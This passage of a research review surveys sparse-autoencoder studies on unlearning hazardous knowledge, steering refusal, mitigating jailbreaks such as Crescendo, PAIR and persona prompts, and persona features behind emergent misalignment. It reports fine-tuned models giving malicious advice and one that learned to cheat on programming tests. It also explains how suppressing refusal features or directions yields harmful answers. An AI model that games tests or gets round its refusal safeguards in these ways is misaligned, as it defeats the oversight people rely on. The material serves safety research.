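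They compared the results with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which changes the model's weights and doesn't use an SAE. RMU trains the model to produce disrupted activations on hazardous text while keeping its activations on Wikipedia text unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing 10 to 50 features could lower the WMDP score about as much as RMU did. Suppressing features lowered scores on unrelated exam subjects more than RMU did, though it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary web text less. RMU also had a side effect in the older model, which chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%.

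Farrell and colleagues tested for side effects with exams in US history, geography, computer science and human aging. They chose subjects unrelated to biology, so their study doesn't measure how much ordinary biology knowledge the model loses. A model that could no longer explain natural selection could still get a perfect score. Some loss of biology knowledge seems likely, given what the evolution feature fires on.

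A model can answer some questions on the hazard test without dangerous knowledge. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions. Without seeing the question, the older model chose the correct option in all 24 orderings of the answers for 39 of its 172 questions. Part of what the researchers removed may have been skill at multiple-choice tests.

### Whether the cost has fallen

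Researchers have since tried to reduce the damage by intervening less often. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) chose features in Gemma 2 2B by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology, a more relevant contrast than Wikipedia. One version of their method suppresses the chosen features only when they fire above a small threshold. Another leaves the biology features unchanged and, when they fire, sets a feature labelled as refusal to a large negative value.

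Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, make the decision for the whole input. They compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\text{tokens on which a chosen feature fires}}{\text{all tokens in } x}$$

If this share is higher than for 95% of ordinary Wikipedia text, they suppress the features on every token. Otherwise they leave the model unchanged, so a single stray activation in a question about history no longer causes damage.

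In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a linear classifier on feature activity instead of editing the features. When the classifier detects that the model is dealing with forbidden knowledge, they replace the model's response with "I don't know." They tested this on the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

| Method | Hazard test, before → after | General test, before → after |
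|---|---|---|
| RMU, as Khoriaty and colleagues ran it | 58.6% → 31.5% | 57.1% → 58.3% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, biology features | 58.6% → 29.9% | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, refusal feature | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 100% → 29.6% | 100% → 99.3% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B | 32.2% → 0% | 35.9% → 34.5% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32.8% → 0% | 36.0% → 35.5% |

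Muhamed and colleagues start from 100% accuracy on hazardous questions because they kept only those that the model answered correctly in every ordering of the answer options. To compare their method with earlier ones, they took the settings for each that forgot the most while keeping at least 99% of the general score. The earlier feature-suppression method of Farrell and colleagues left 59% of the hazardous answers correct, RMU left 50%, and the method of Muhamed and colleagues left 30%.

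Khoriaty and colleagues' results are less clearly an improvement. Their refusal version suppressed the most hazardous knowledge and had the best combined score, but it lost 3.6 points on the general test, while RMU lost none.

Li and colleagues' scores of zero overstate how much hazardous knowledge their method removes. An answer of "I don't know" counts as wrong, whereas guessing would score about 25%. These small models scored only 32–33% without the method, so they had little hazardous knowledge to remove. The zeros show that the classifier recognises the hazardous questions, but it also wrongly blocks some harmless ones.

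Some of those false alarms came from a feature unrelated to hacking. It fired on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the classifier's cybersecurity training text. The bioweapons classifier that relied on requests for academic formatting had much the same problem.

Suppressing hazardous knowledge with small side effects doesn't necessarily require sparse features. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers activations away from targeted representations in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Zephyr's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to random guessing, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

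Researchers' tests for side effects mostly avoid the subjects where the damage should be greatest. Muhamed and colleagues leave biology out of the general test when they remove biology knowledge from a model, and leave out computer science instead when they remove cybersecurity knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues tested the same four subjects as Farrell and colleagues, although they already had a collection of harmless biology text. Li and colleagues report MMLU as one average, which would fall by no more than half a point if a model lost a whole subject, such as computer security.

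### One feature, many contexts

Predicting side effects would be easier if removing a feature always did the same thing to the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They collected up to 64 contexts in which a feature was active, removed it in each, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Let $L_c$ stand for the rest of the model in context $c$, which turns an activation into a score for every possible next token. The effect of removing feature $i$ is

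$$\Delta_i^{(c)}=L_c\left(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-s_i\mathbf{d}_i\right)-L_c\left(\hat{\mathbf{x}}\right)$$

Both terms start from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so its reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the feature. The researchers scaled each effect to length one, giving $\mathbf{v}^{(1)},\dots,\mathbf{v}^{(n)}$ for the $n$ contexts, and averaged the similarity of every pair:

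$$C_i=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\mathbf{v}^{(a)}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{(b)}$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature shifts the scores in the same direction every time. A low value can have several causes, so the researchers also checked for simpler patterns, in which the effects lie along one line but sometimes point the opposite way, fall into a few groups, or stay within a few dimensions.

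Removing a feature changes the activation along the same direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, in every context, so any difference in which outputs the removal favours must come from the later layers. In the researchers' example, removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another.

The experiments used the middle of Gemma 2 2B and three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features: ReLU with a sparsity penalty, top-k, and nested (Matryoshka) top-k. The one factual task was to name the country a city is in. In the other four, the model had to copy from a random sequence of words, look up an arbitrary label, complete rules with made-up words, or translate single words. None of the tasks concerned safety.

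| | ReLU | Top-k | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and country: features selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| With enough effects to analyse | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Effects showing some simpler structure | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Effects in one consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Other four tasks: features selected | 135 | 50 | 54 |
| Effects in one consistent direction | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 10,632 city-and-country features with enough data, only 25 (about one in 400) had one consistent effect. The simpler structure in the third row usually spans several directions. In the other four tasks, 3 of the 239 selected features had a consistent effect. This is less surprising, because a feature that helps a model copy words has to raise the score of a different word each time.

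Inconsistent effects can still be important. Removing nine features from the top-k dictionary cut the model's accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 94% on average.

The city-and-country result may make effects look more scattered than they are. The selection method picked 12,900 features from the ReLU dictionary, about a fifth of the total, for a single kind of fact. Many of these probably have little to do with countries, so their effects would be scattered anyway. More than half of the 10,632 fitted none of the patterns the researchers defined, and the boundaries between the patterns depend on thresholds they chose. Hoang and colleagues also tested only one layer of one small model.

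If harm features behave the same way, researchers need to test more than one prompt to learn what suppressing one does. The hazard features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with this, since they could support either a refusal or a safety warning depending on which other features were active.

### Shared representations or heavy-handed interventions

Side effects can come from the model, from the way researchers intervene, or from both at once. Suppose the model detects some other concept by measuring how far the activation points along a direction $\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ has length one. Pushing the activation by $c$ along the unit direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ changes that measurement by

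$$c\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)$$

In an invented example, each concept normally has a strength of 10 and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1. When the first concept is active at its normal strength, the second measurement rises by only 1, which is probably too small to matter. A push of 50 along the first direction raises it by 5, and a push of 200 raises it by 20, twice the second concept's normal strength. Changes in later layers complicate this calculation, but they don't remove the basic problem that a small overlap matters when the push is large.

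RMU lowered Gemma's WMDP score about as much as suppressing features did, with less loss on unrelated exam subjects, so the extra loss from suppressing features wasn't necessary to remove the hazardous knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues reduced the loss further, largely by not intervening on most harmless inputs, which suggests that features firing on stray tokens caused much of it.

In a more direct test, Farrell and colleagues replaced the features' directions. They still used the chosen biology features to determine when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text, so the content of the biology directions mattered. In the older Gemma, random directions worked just as well. The biology features in that model apparently served to detect biology questions, and almost any large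 push was enough to spoil the answer.

Khoriaty and colleagues pushed a model strongly away from refusal, which would normally make it more willing to answer. Instead, its score on hazardous questions fell almost to the level of guessing. The push most likely disrupted the model's computation rather than removing its knowledge of biology. When the researchers attacked the model with text designed to recover its answers, it produced gibberish.

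Claude's linked answers on abortion and immigration are the best evidence here for a connection within the model itself, because a written instruction also produced them. The gender feature's effect on age bias is harder to classify. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause, because the effect appeared at steering strengths that left general ability mostly intact. But strong steering could still produce the effect if the gender and age directions overlap slightly.

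Anthropic suggests gentler interventions that would help separate these explanations, such as rescaling a feature only where it is already active, or steering only while Claude writes its answer. An age effect that shrank in proportion to the steering strength would point to a real overlap, while one that vanished under a gentler method would look more like an artifact of the original technique.

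## Changing refusal through features: how localised the effect is

Refusal is useful for testing how precisely SAE features can change a model, because researchers can also change refusal without an SAE and compare the side effects. A change to refusal is localised if it alters only a small part of the model's activity and leaves other behaviour roughly as it was. The groups of harmful-request and refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that localised changes are possible, but the inconsistent effects of single features in Gemma suggest that they are harder to achieve.

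### The refusal direction

The method without a dictionary comes from Andy Arditi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that a single direction in activation space controls refusal in chat models. Kissane and colleagues used this refusal direction to compare dictionaries. When researchers remove it from a model's activations, the model stops refusing harmful requests, and when they amplify it, the model refuses even harmless ones (summarised in Hawasly and Boughorbel, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers call such a direction dense because it generally involves nearly all the numbers in the activation vector, not just a few features.

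Hawasly and Boughorbel computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Some directions were nearly the same, such as those for hate speech and for help with crime, which had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while others were almost at right angles. One of the eleven came from contrasting prompts that only sound dangerous with ordinary harmless prompts, and its cosine similarity to the crime direction was 0.72. So a good part of what pushes a model towards refusing to help with a crime may be how alarming the request sounds.

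They then steered Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Without steering, each model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. At high strength, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model word its refusals. One made Gemma stress that it isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. Hawasly and Boughorbel compare the effect to a single control knob. Turning it up makes the model refuse more without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

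### Turning up one refusal feature

An SAE feature might do better if it captured only the part of this direction that concerns harm. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tested this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. They trained a top-k SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They then looked for candidate features by recording which ones fired while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and fewer than 100 fired on two or more tokens of the reply. After testing candidates on 250 varied prompts, they chose the one that raised refusals of harmful prompts most consistently and clamped it to a strength of 10 or 12.

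They compared this with adding an instruction to consider safety before answering. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems, and Crescendo is an attack that leads a model towards harmful content over several conversation turns.

| | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
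| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The feature clearly controls refusal across many kinds of harm, although the team found it with a single prompt about a firebomb. But its side effects are very large. At a strength of 12, the model refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts and got most of the maths problems wrong.

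The steered model lost accuracy because it gave wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused an exam or maths question. On MMLU, it chose option C much more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including topics unrelated to harm, such as mathematics. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 61%.

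O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that refusal features may be more deeply entangled with a model's general abilities than people had thought. Their control experiment points to a different explanation. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which had also been active during the Molotov refusal, accuracy fell by at least as much as it had with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. When they discuss this experiment, they attribute the losses to the limitations of feature steering in general.

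The second explanation has better support. In Anthropic's study of 29 features, general ability also fell when the strength went outside roughly the same range, whatever the feature meant. The philosophy and refusal features could still both be entangled with general ability. Testing a push of the same size in a random direction would help distinguish these explanations by showing how much damage comes from the size of the push alone.

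### What a fair comparison has to match

A method can look precise because researchers applied it weakly or compared it with a crude one. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed a test to rule out both explanations. They weakened refusal, either by suppressing a set of refusal-related SAE features or by steering against the refusal direction, and measured how often a model then gave a harmful answer to a prompt it had previously refused. They tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

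They call the procedure Matched Coherence-Gated Evaluation. It can match the two methods on four things:

- **Behaviour.** The researchers compare settings that produce the same rate of harmful answers and see which does more damage to other abilities.
- **Size of change.** They compare settings that change the activations by the same relative amount, $\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|/\|\mathbf{x}\|$, and see which produces more harmful answers.
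- **Layer.** They apply the refusal direction only at the layer where the SAE works, because people usually apply it at every layer.
- **Subspace.** They keep only the part of the refusal direction that a weighted sum of the chosen features' directions could produce.

"Coherence-gated" means that an answer counts as harmful only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels it unsafe and it also passes an automatic check for signs of gibberish, such as repeated phrases. A second classifier, from HarmBench, then judges whether the answer does what the user asked.

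Without the check for gibberish, the study would have counted incoherent answers as harmful, because Llama Guard classified some of them as unsafe. When the researchers suppressed 3,200 features in Gemma 2 9B, only 31% of its answers were coherent. One person read 30 answers that Llama Guard had classified as unsafe but the check had rejected, and found that all 30 were degenerate text. Of 30 answers that passed the check after the researchers suppressed 1,600 features, 25 were actually harmful.

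### How the advantage reversed

The most complete results are for Gemma 2 9B, with 960 test prompts. When Luo and colleagues matched the two methods on behaviour, the harmful-answer rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the damage to other abilities was similar at the lower rates.

With only the size of the change matched and the refusal direction applied at every layer, SAE features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers than the refusal direction did. At the two smaller sizes, they did not measurably lower exam or maths scores. This comparison alone would suggest that the features act on refusal more precisely.

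But steering at every layer spreads the same total change thinly through the whole model, while the features concentrate it in one place. Once the refusal direction also acted only at the SAE's layer, the result reversed:

| Size of change | SAE features | Refusal direction, same layer | Refusal direction, same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
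| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

At the largest size, features produced 0.29 fewer harmful answers per prompt than the direction at the same layer, and 0.20 fewer than the direction limited to the same subspace. They also did more damage at that size, with GSM8K scores 11 to 12 points lower. The second classifier ranked the methods in the same order.

Luo and colleagues say that the subspace-limited direction outperformed the features at every size of change, which slightly overstates the result. At the smallest size, the gap between them was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and it was 0.3 points with the second classifier. The evidence for the reversal comes mostly from the larger changes.

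The result is evidence against SAE features being a more precise tool, but it is consistent with refusal being fairly separate from other abilities. Suppressing 800 refusal-related features left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged and didn't make the model refuse more harmless prompts. Suppressing 1,600 random features hardly affected refusal but cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 38%. So the refusal-related features differ meaningfully from a random selection, and much of the model's mathematical ability doesn't depend on them. But suppressing the 800 features produced harmful answers to only about one prompt in six, and removing refusal fully might have damaged other abilities more.

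### Whether 3,200 features is sparse

Luo and colleagues suppressed sets of 50 to 3,200 features from a dictionary of about 16,000. The largest set is about a fifth of the dictionary, and the three in the table above, with 400, 800 and 1,600 features, are between 2% and 10% of it.

These interventions are still sparse in one sense. Only a small share of a dictionary's features fire on any one token, and suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing, so an intervention on 800 features changes far fewer than 800 on each token. But people hoped SAEs would let them locate a behaviour in a few features they could read and check. A person would need days to examine 800 features properly, and many of the 800 have little to do with refusal.

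The link to refusal weakens quickly down the feature ranking. Luo and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how much more strongly features fired on refused prompts than on answered ones. The average difference was 0.53 for the top 50 features, 0.13 for the top 800, and 0.01 for those ranked 2,401 to 3,200.

Geometry gives another reason to doubt that the larger sets locate anything. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so 1,600 directions chosen at random could already reproduce a large part of any other direction. The expected share of its length is about

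$$\sqrt{\frac{1600}{3584}}\approx 0.67$$

The 1,600 chosen features captured 0.84 of the refusal direction's length, which is somewhat better than chance. Smaller sets beat chance by more, with 400 chosen features capturing 0.68, against about 0.33 for 400 random directions. At 3,200 features, even random directions would capture about 0.94, so restricting the refusal direction to the features' subspace would barely change it.

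No single feature controlled refusal on its own. Suppressing the feature most closely tied to refusal raised the harmful-answer rate to at most 4%, and the average effect of suppressing one of the top features was below 0.2%. The set of selected features was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the selection with three different groups of prompts, 671 features appeared in all three lists of 800.

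Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) changed refusal with far fewer features in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 20 features per prompt, drawn from all layers of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning scores mostly fell only slightly, although Llama's fell more on one set of science questions. In this experiment, the team chose a new set of features for every prompt and tested it on that same prompt, so the results don't show that any one set would work on other prompts.

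However, seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared for all seven kinds of harm, and these generally had more influence on refusal than the features specific to one kind. Suppressing the specific features weakened the recurring ones by about half in both models, while suppressing random sets of features a hundred times larger weakened them by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This fits the two-layer account of refusal in Haiku. Hawasly and Boughorbel similarly report a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with a long tail of features for particular styles and subjects.

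Refusal features also seem to be redundant. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found some that stay dormant until others are suppressed. A feature with a backup can therefore look unimportant when researchers suppress it alone. So although no single feature in Gemma 2 9B acted as a switch for refusal, some features on the list may still contribute a lot.

### Larger and smaller models

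On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, SAE features did much better than the refusal direction, but Luo and colleagues applied the direction at every layer in both models and didn't repeat the same-layer comparison.

In Llama, suppressing features produced 30 to 38 percentage points more harmful answers than changing the refusal direction by the same amount. Changing the direction at every layer barely worked, with the rate of harmful answers reaching only 5.7% even when the change was more than twice as large as any made with features. Hawasly and Boughorbel similarly found that Llama still refused between a third and two-thirds of harmful prompts after they removed refusal directions, depending on which direction they removed. They suggest that Llama has several redundant routes to refusal.

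In Gemma 2 27B, suppressing 1,600 features produced harmful answers to 75% of the prompts, and 98% of the answers were coherent. Intervening on the direction at every layer produced harmful answers to 43%, with a change more than twice as large. The researchers had to run this model in a compressed form that solved only 12% of the GSM8K problems even without an intervention, so they couldn't measure the damage to its abilities.

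A similar advantage for features disappeared in Gemma 2 9B under the fairer comparison, so neither result establishes that features are more precise. The advantage might survive that comparison in Llama, but using the direction at every layer is such a weak baseline that its failure there is little evidence of how a same-layer direction would perform.

In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, suppressing features lowered GSM8K accuracy by 44 to 50 percentage points more than using the refusal direction did. When 1,600 features were suppressed, Llama Guard classified answers to 48% of the prompts as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier did so for fewer than 1%. The two classifiers gave roughly similar results for the answers the same model produced when the refusal direction was used. Yeo and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier for their work on Gemma 2 2B, partly because they noticed that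 Llama Guard misjudged incoherent text, so Llama Guard's errors probably don't explain their result.

### Strengthening refusal in Gemma

Luo and colleagues also ran the comparison in the direction a company would want, by making Gemma 2 9B refuse more. The unmodified model complied with 91% of the harmful requests in their test prompts, and its accuracy was 70% on GSM8K and 69% on MMLU.

| | SAE features turned up | Refusal direction added |
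|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 17% | 18% |
| Size of change | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 51% | 68% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63% | 68% |

For nearly the same improvement in safety, using the features lowered the maths score by 19 points, compared with 2 for the direction. Stronger settings widened the gap. When the features had brought harmful answers close to zero, the model solved only 4% of the maths problems. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' findings in Phi-3 Mini.

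Suppressing the features did this damage while changing the activations less, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how localised its effects are. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that size is only a proxy, but they still describe suppressing features as the more surgical way to remove a behaviour. That claim fits their comparison with the every-layer direction but not their same-layer results on Gemma 2 9B.

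### A defence that uses features as a filter

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), at Apple and ETH Zurich, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They placed harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts and compared the features on the same words with and without the jailbreak. They used a statistical test to select the features that shifted consistently. Their defence then adds back, on every token, what the jailbreak typically removes.

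The researchers tried it on four models and thirteen attacks, eight of which they had not used to build it. They measured side effects with a test of instruction following, a fluency rating and MMLU. The table gives safety scores out of 100 on twelve of the attacks, for the strongest setting at which none of these three measures fell by more than ten points. The dense method is a direction computed from the same kind of prompts and applied at the same layer. The reminder is a short instruction to be responsible, added without changing the model's activations.

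| | Undefended | Feature-based defence | Dense direction | Written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

The features did better in three models and about equally well in Gemma 2 9B, where Luo and colleagues found that using a same-layer direction removes the features' advantage. In Llama, the written reminder worked better than both steering methods and had almost no downside.

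The feature-based defence had a larger advantage over the dense direction against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. With a looser limit of 25 points on side effects, the feature-based defence scored 67 in Llama and the dense direction 18. In Gemma 2 9B the scores were 34 and 22. The main side effect was that the models followed instructions steadily less well as safety rose, while MMLU scores fell little in most of them.

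Assogba and colleagues think O'Brien's group saw such heavy losses because it steered only a handful of features. Assogba's defence often needed tens or hundreds. The choice of features also mattered a great deal. When Assogba's group chose features for Llama without the word-by-word comparison or the statistical test, the model became safe but almost useless. The effect of dictionary sparsity was less clear, with no consistent trend across 13 SAEs of differing sparsity.

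These results don't quite contradict those of Luo and colleagues, because the defence isn't really an alternative to a dense direction. It adds a fixed amount to each selected feature, whatever the prompt. If $m_i$ is the average amount by which jailbreaks weaken feature $i$, and $S$ is the set of selected features, the whole intervention reduces to

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+c\sum_{i\in S}m_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

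The sum is one vector, which researchers can compute once and then use without the SAE. Assogba and colleagues tested this on all four models and found that dropping the SAE made a negligible difference. Both methods therefore push along a single dense direction, and the features contribute by filtering out parts of the shift that have little to do with the jailbreak. The same word-by-word comparison without an SAE failed to improve safety, so the filtering seems to need the SAE's dictionary.

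Many of the selected features have labels that seem unrelated to safety. Among the top 25 in Llama, the first concerns freedom of speech and assembly, but others are labelled as music artists, health-conscious drinks, Java classes and circular shapes. The text that activates the music feature often mentions dangerous behaviour, which makes its label less surprising, but most of the others have no obvious link of this kind. All 25 features were weaker inside a jailbreak, and 19 didn't fire there at all. Twenty of the 25 also had almost the same average strength on the plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.0. That would be a strange coincidence if they responded to twenty unrelated subjects, so they may respond to something the plain requests have in common, such as coming at the start of a prompt.

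## Which features change when training changes a model's conduct

In the refusal experiments, researchers adjusted the activation of chosen features and observed how the model's behaviour changed. In other studies, they start with a model whose conduct has already changed through training and look for the features that changed with it. If those features concern only wrongdoing, that would suggest that safety is a separate part of the model, whereas ordinary features, such as those for satire or for giving advice, would suggest that training has put general concepts to a new use.

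Most of these studies analyze both versions of a model with a single SAE trained on one of them. This method can find existing features that became more active but misses any feature that the training created, so it is biased towards the conclusion that training reuses old features. The steering tests are therefore more informative than the comparison, because they could have shown that the old features had no effect on conduct.

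### Bad advice and the toxic persona

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice listed robbing a bank first.

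To find out what had changed inside the model, the group used a top-k SAE with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, using pretraining text. They ran the chat model and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts likely to bring out misconduct, and computed how much each feature's average strength had changed:

$$\Delta_i=\bar{s}_i^{\text{ fine-tuned}}-\bar{s}_i^{\text{ original}}$$

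They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and ranked the features by it. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, using a push 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. For the 40 features that affected conduct most, they looked for the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, then kept the ten features that caused the most misconduct. The feature with the strongest effect, the "toxic persona", had only the tenth-largest increase. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so the size of a feature's change is a poor guide to its effect.

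In ordinary web text, the toxic persona feature fires mostly on quotations from morally dubious people. Its strongest examples include a transcript of wartime airmen joking about the mansions they shelled and a news report on an annual award for sexist remarks. In chat data it fires on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without scruples. The feature's peak strength distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The feature therefore seems to track a kind of speaker rather than harmful topics or harmful requests.

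Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misconduct. Different features produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

A further experiment suggests why training on wrong car advice would strengthen a feature for unpleasant characters. Wang and colleagues turned the feature up in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training examples. The prediction loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours strengthening the feature, which also brings out the rest of the character's behaviour.

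The feature may also give early warning of misconduct. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while scores on the group's misconduct test stayed at zero until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Its activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero on the misconduct test but did worse on tests of deception.

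The group also found a feature in the cheating model that fires when one character in a conversation lies to another. Turning it up in GPT-4o made the model more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. Features with similar labels were mostly inactive when Gemma 2 lied in the hidden-role game, so a feature that can cause deception may still be a poor detector of it.

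### The features that training turned down

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, instead examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Increasing the activity of some of these features restored good conduct. The table lists the ten strongest features from each study.

| Turning up causes misconduct | Turning up restores good conduct |
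|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Explanatory content |
| Sarcastic advice | Sad news |
| Sarcasm and satire | Answers in question-and-answer text (first feature) |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Answers in question-and-answer text (second feature) |
| "What not to do" | Quotes in official announcements |
| Conflict in fiction | Directive advice |
| Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Planning advice |
| Understatement | Lifestyle advice |
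| Scathing reviews | Supportive peer advice |
| First-person narrative | Formal documentation |

None of the labels on the right mentions safety or ethics, but they may understate the connection, because the directions of some advice features align with output words such as "responsibly", "dignity" and "ethical".

The explanatory-content feature fell more than any other. Turning it up brought both misconduct and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while every other restoring feature increased incoherence. On web text it fires on instructional and consumer advice. In chats it is strongest on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and it is the strongest feature there. OpenAI therefore calls it an "assistant persona" feature. Turning it down made the answers abstract and whimsical.

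Whimsical answers are not malicious, which fits an asymmetry in the results. Many of the features that best restored good conduct did little to cause misconduct when suppressed, whereas the persona features could both cause misconduct and restore good conduct. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the persona features drive misconduct and the assistant features protect against it.

### The same search in open models

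Because GPT-4o's weights are private, outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. They averaged each model's activations just before its reply, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked features by how closely their directions matched the change. From the top 200 of 131,072 features, they picked ten per model by hand.

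One of Llama's features fires on jailbreaks that ask for an "AntiGPT", a chatbot that does the opposite of what it should, and also on antonyms in general. Another fires on requests for nonsense. When the researchers turned this feature up and asked how to make a quick buck, the model recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time. Qwen's ten features include ones for sarcasm, hopelessness and fictional villains such as Sauron. Setting each model's ten features to zero substantially reduced its misconduct without hurting coherence, but some misconduct remained.

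Fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of these features, though less than fine-tuning on bad advice did. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model suppresses such features and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes common to both would cancel out. They did this for medicine, law and security in four open models. The models trained on harmful advice misbehaved in 17–35% of their answers, and those trained on good advice in less than 1%.

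Most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no apparent connection with alignment. They concerned the structure of conversations, particular tokens or the layout of prompts. The researchers used the labels to pick about 30 promising candidates per model, and steering with one in five of these caused misconduct:

| Model | Candidates | Caused misconduct | Strongest feature | Highest misconduct rate |
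|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

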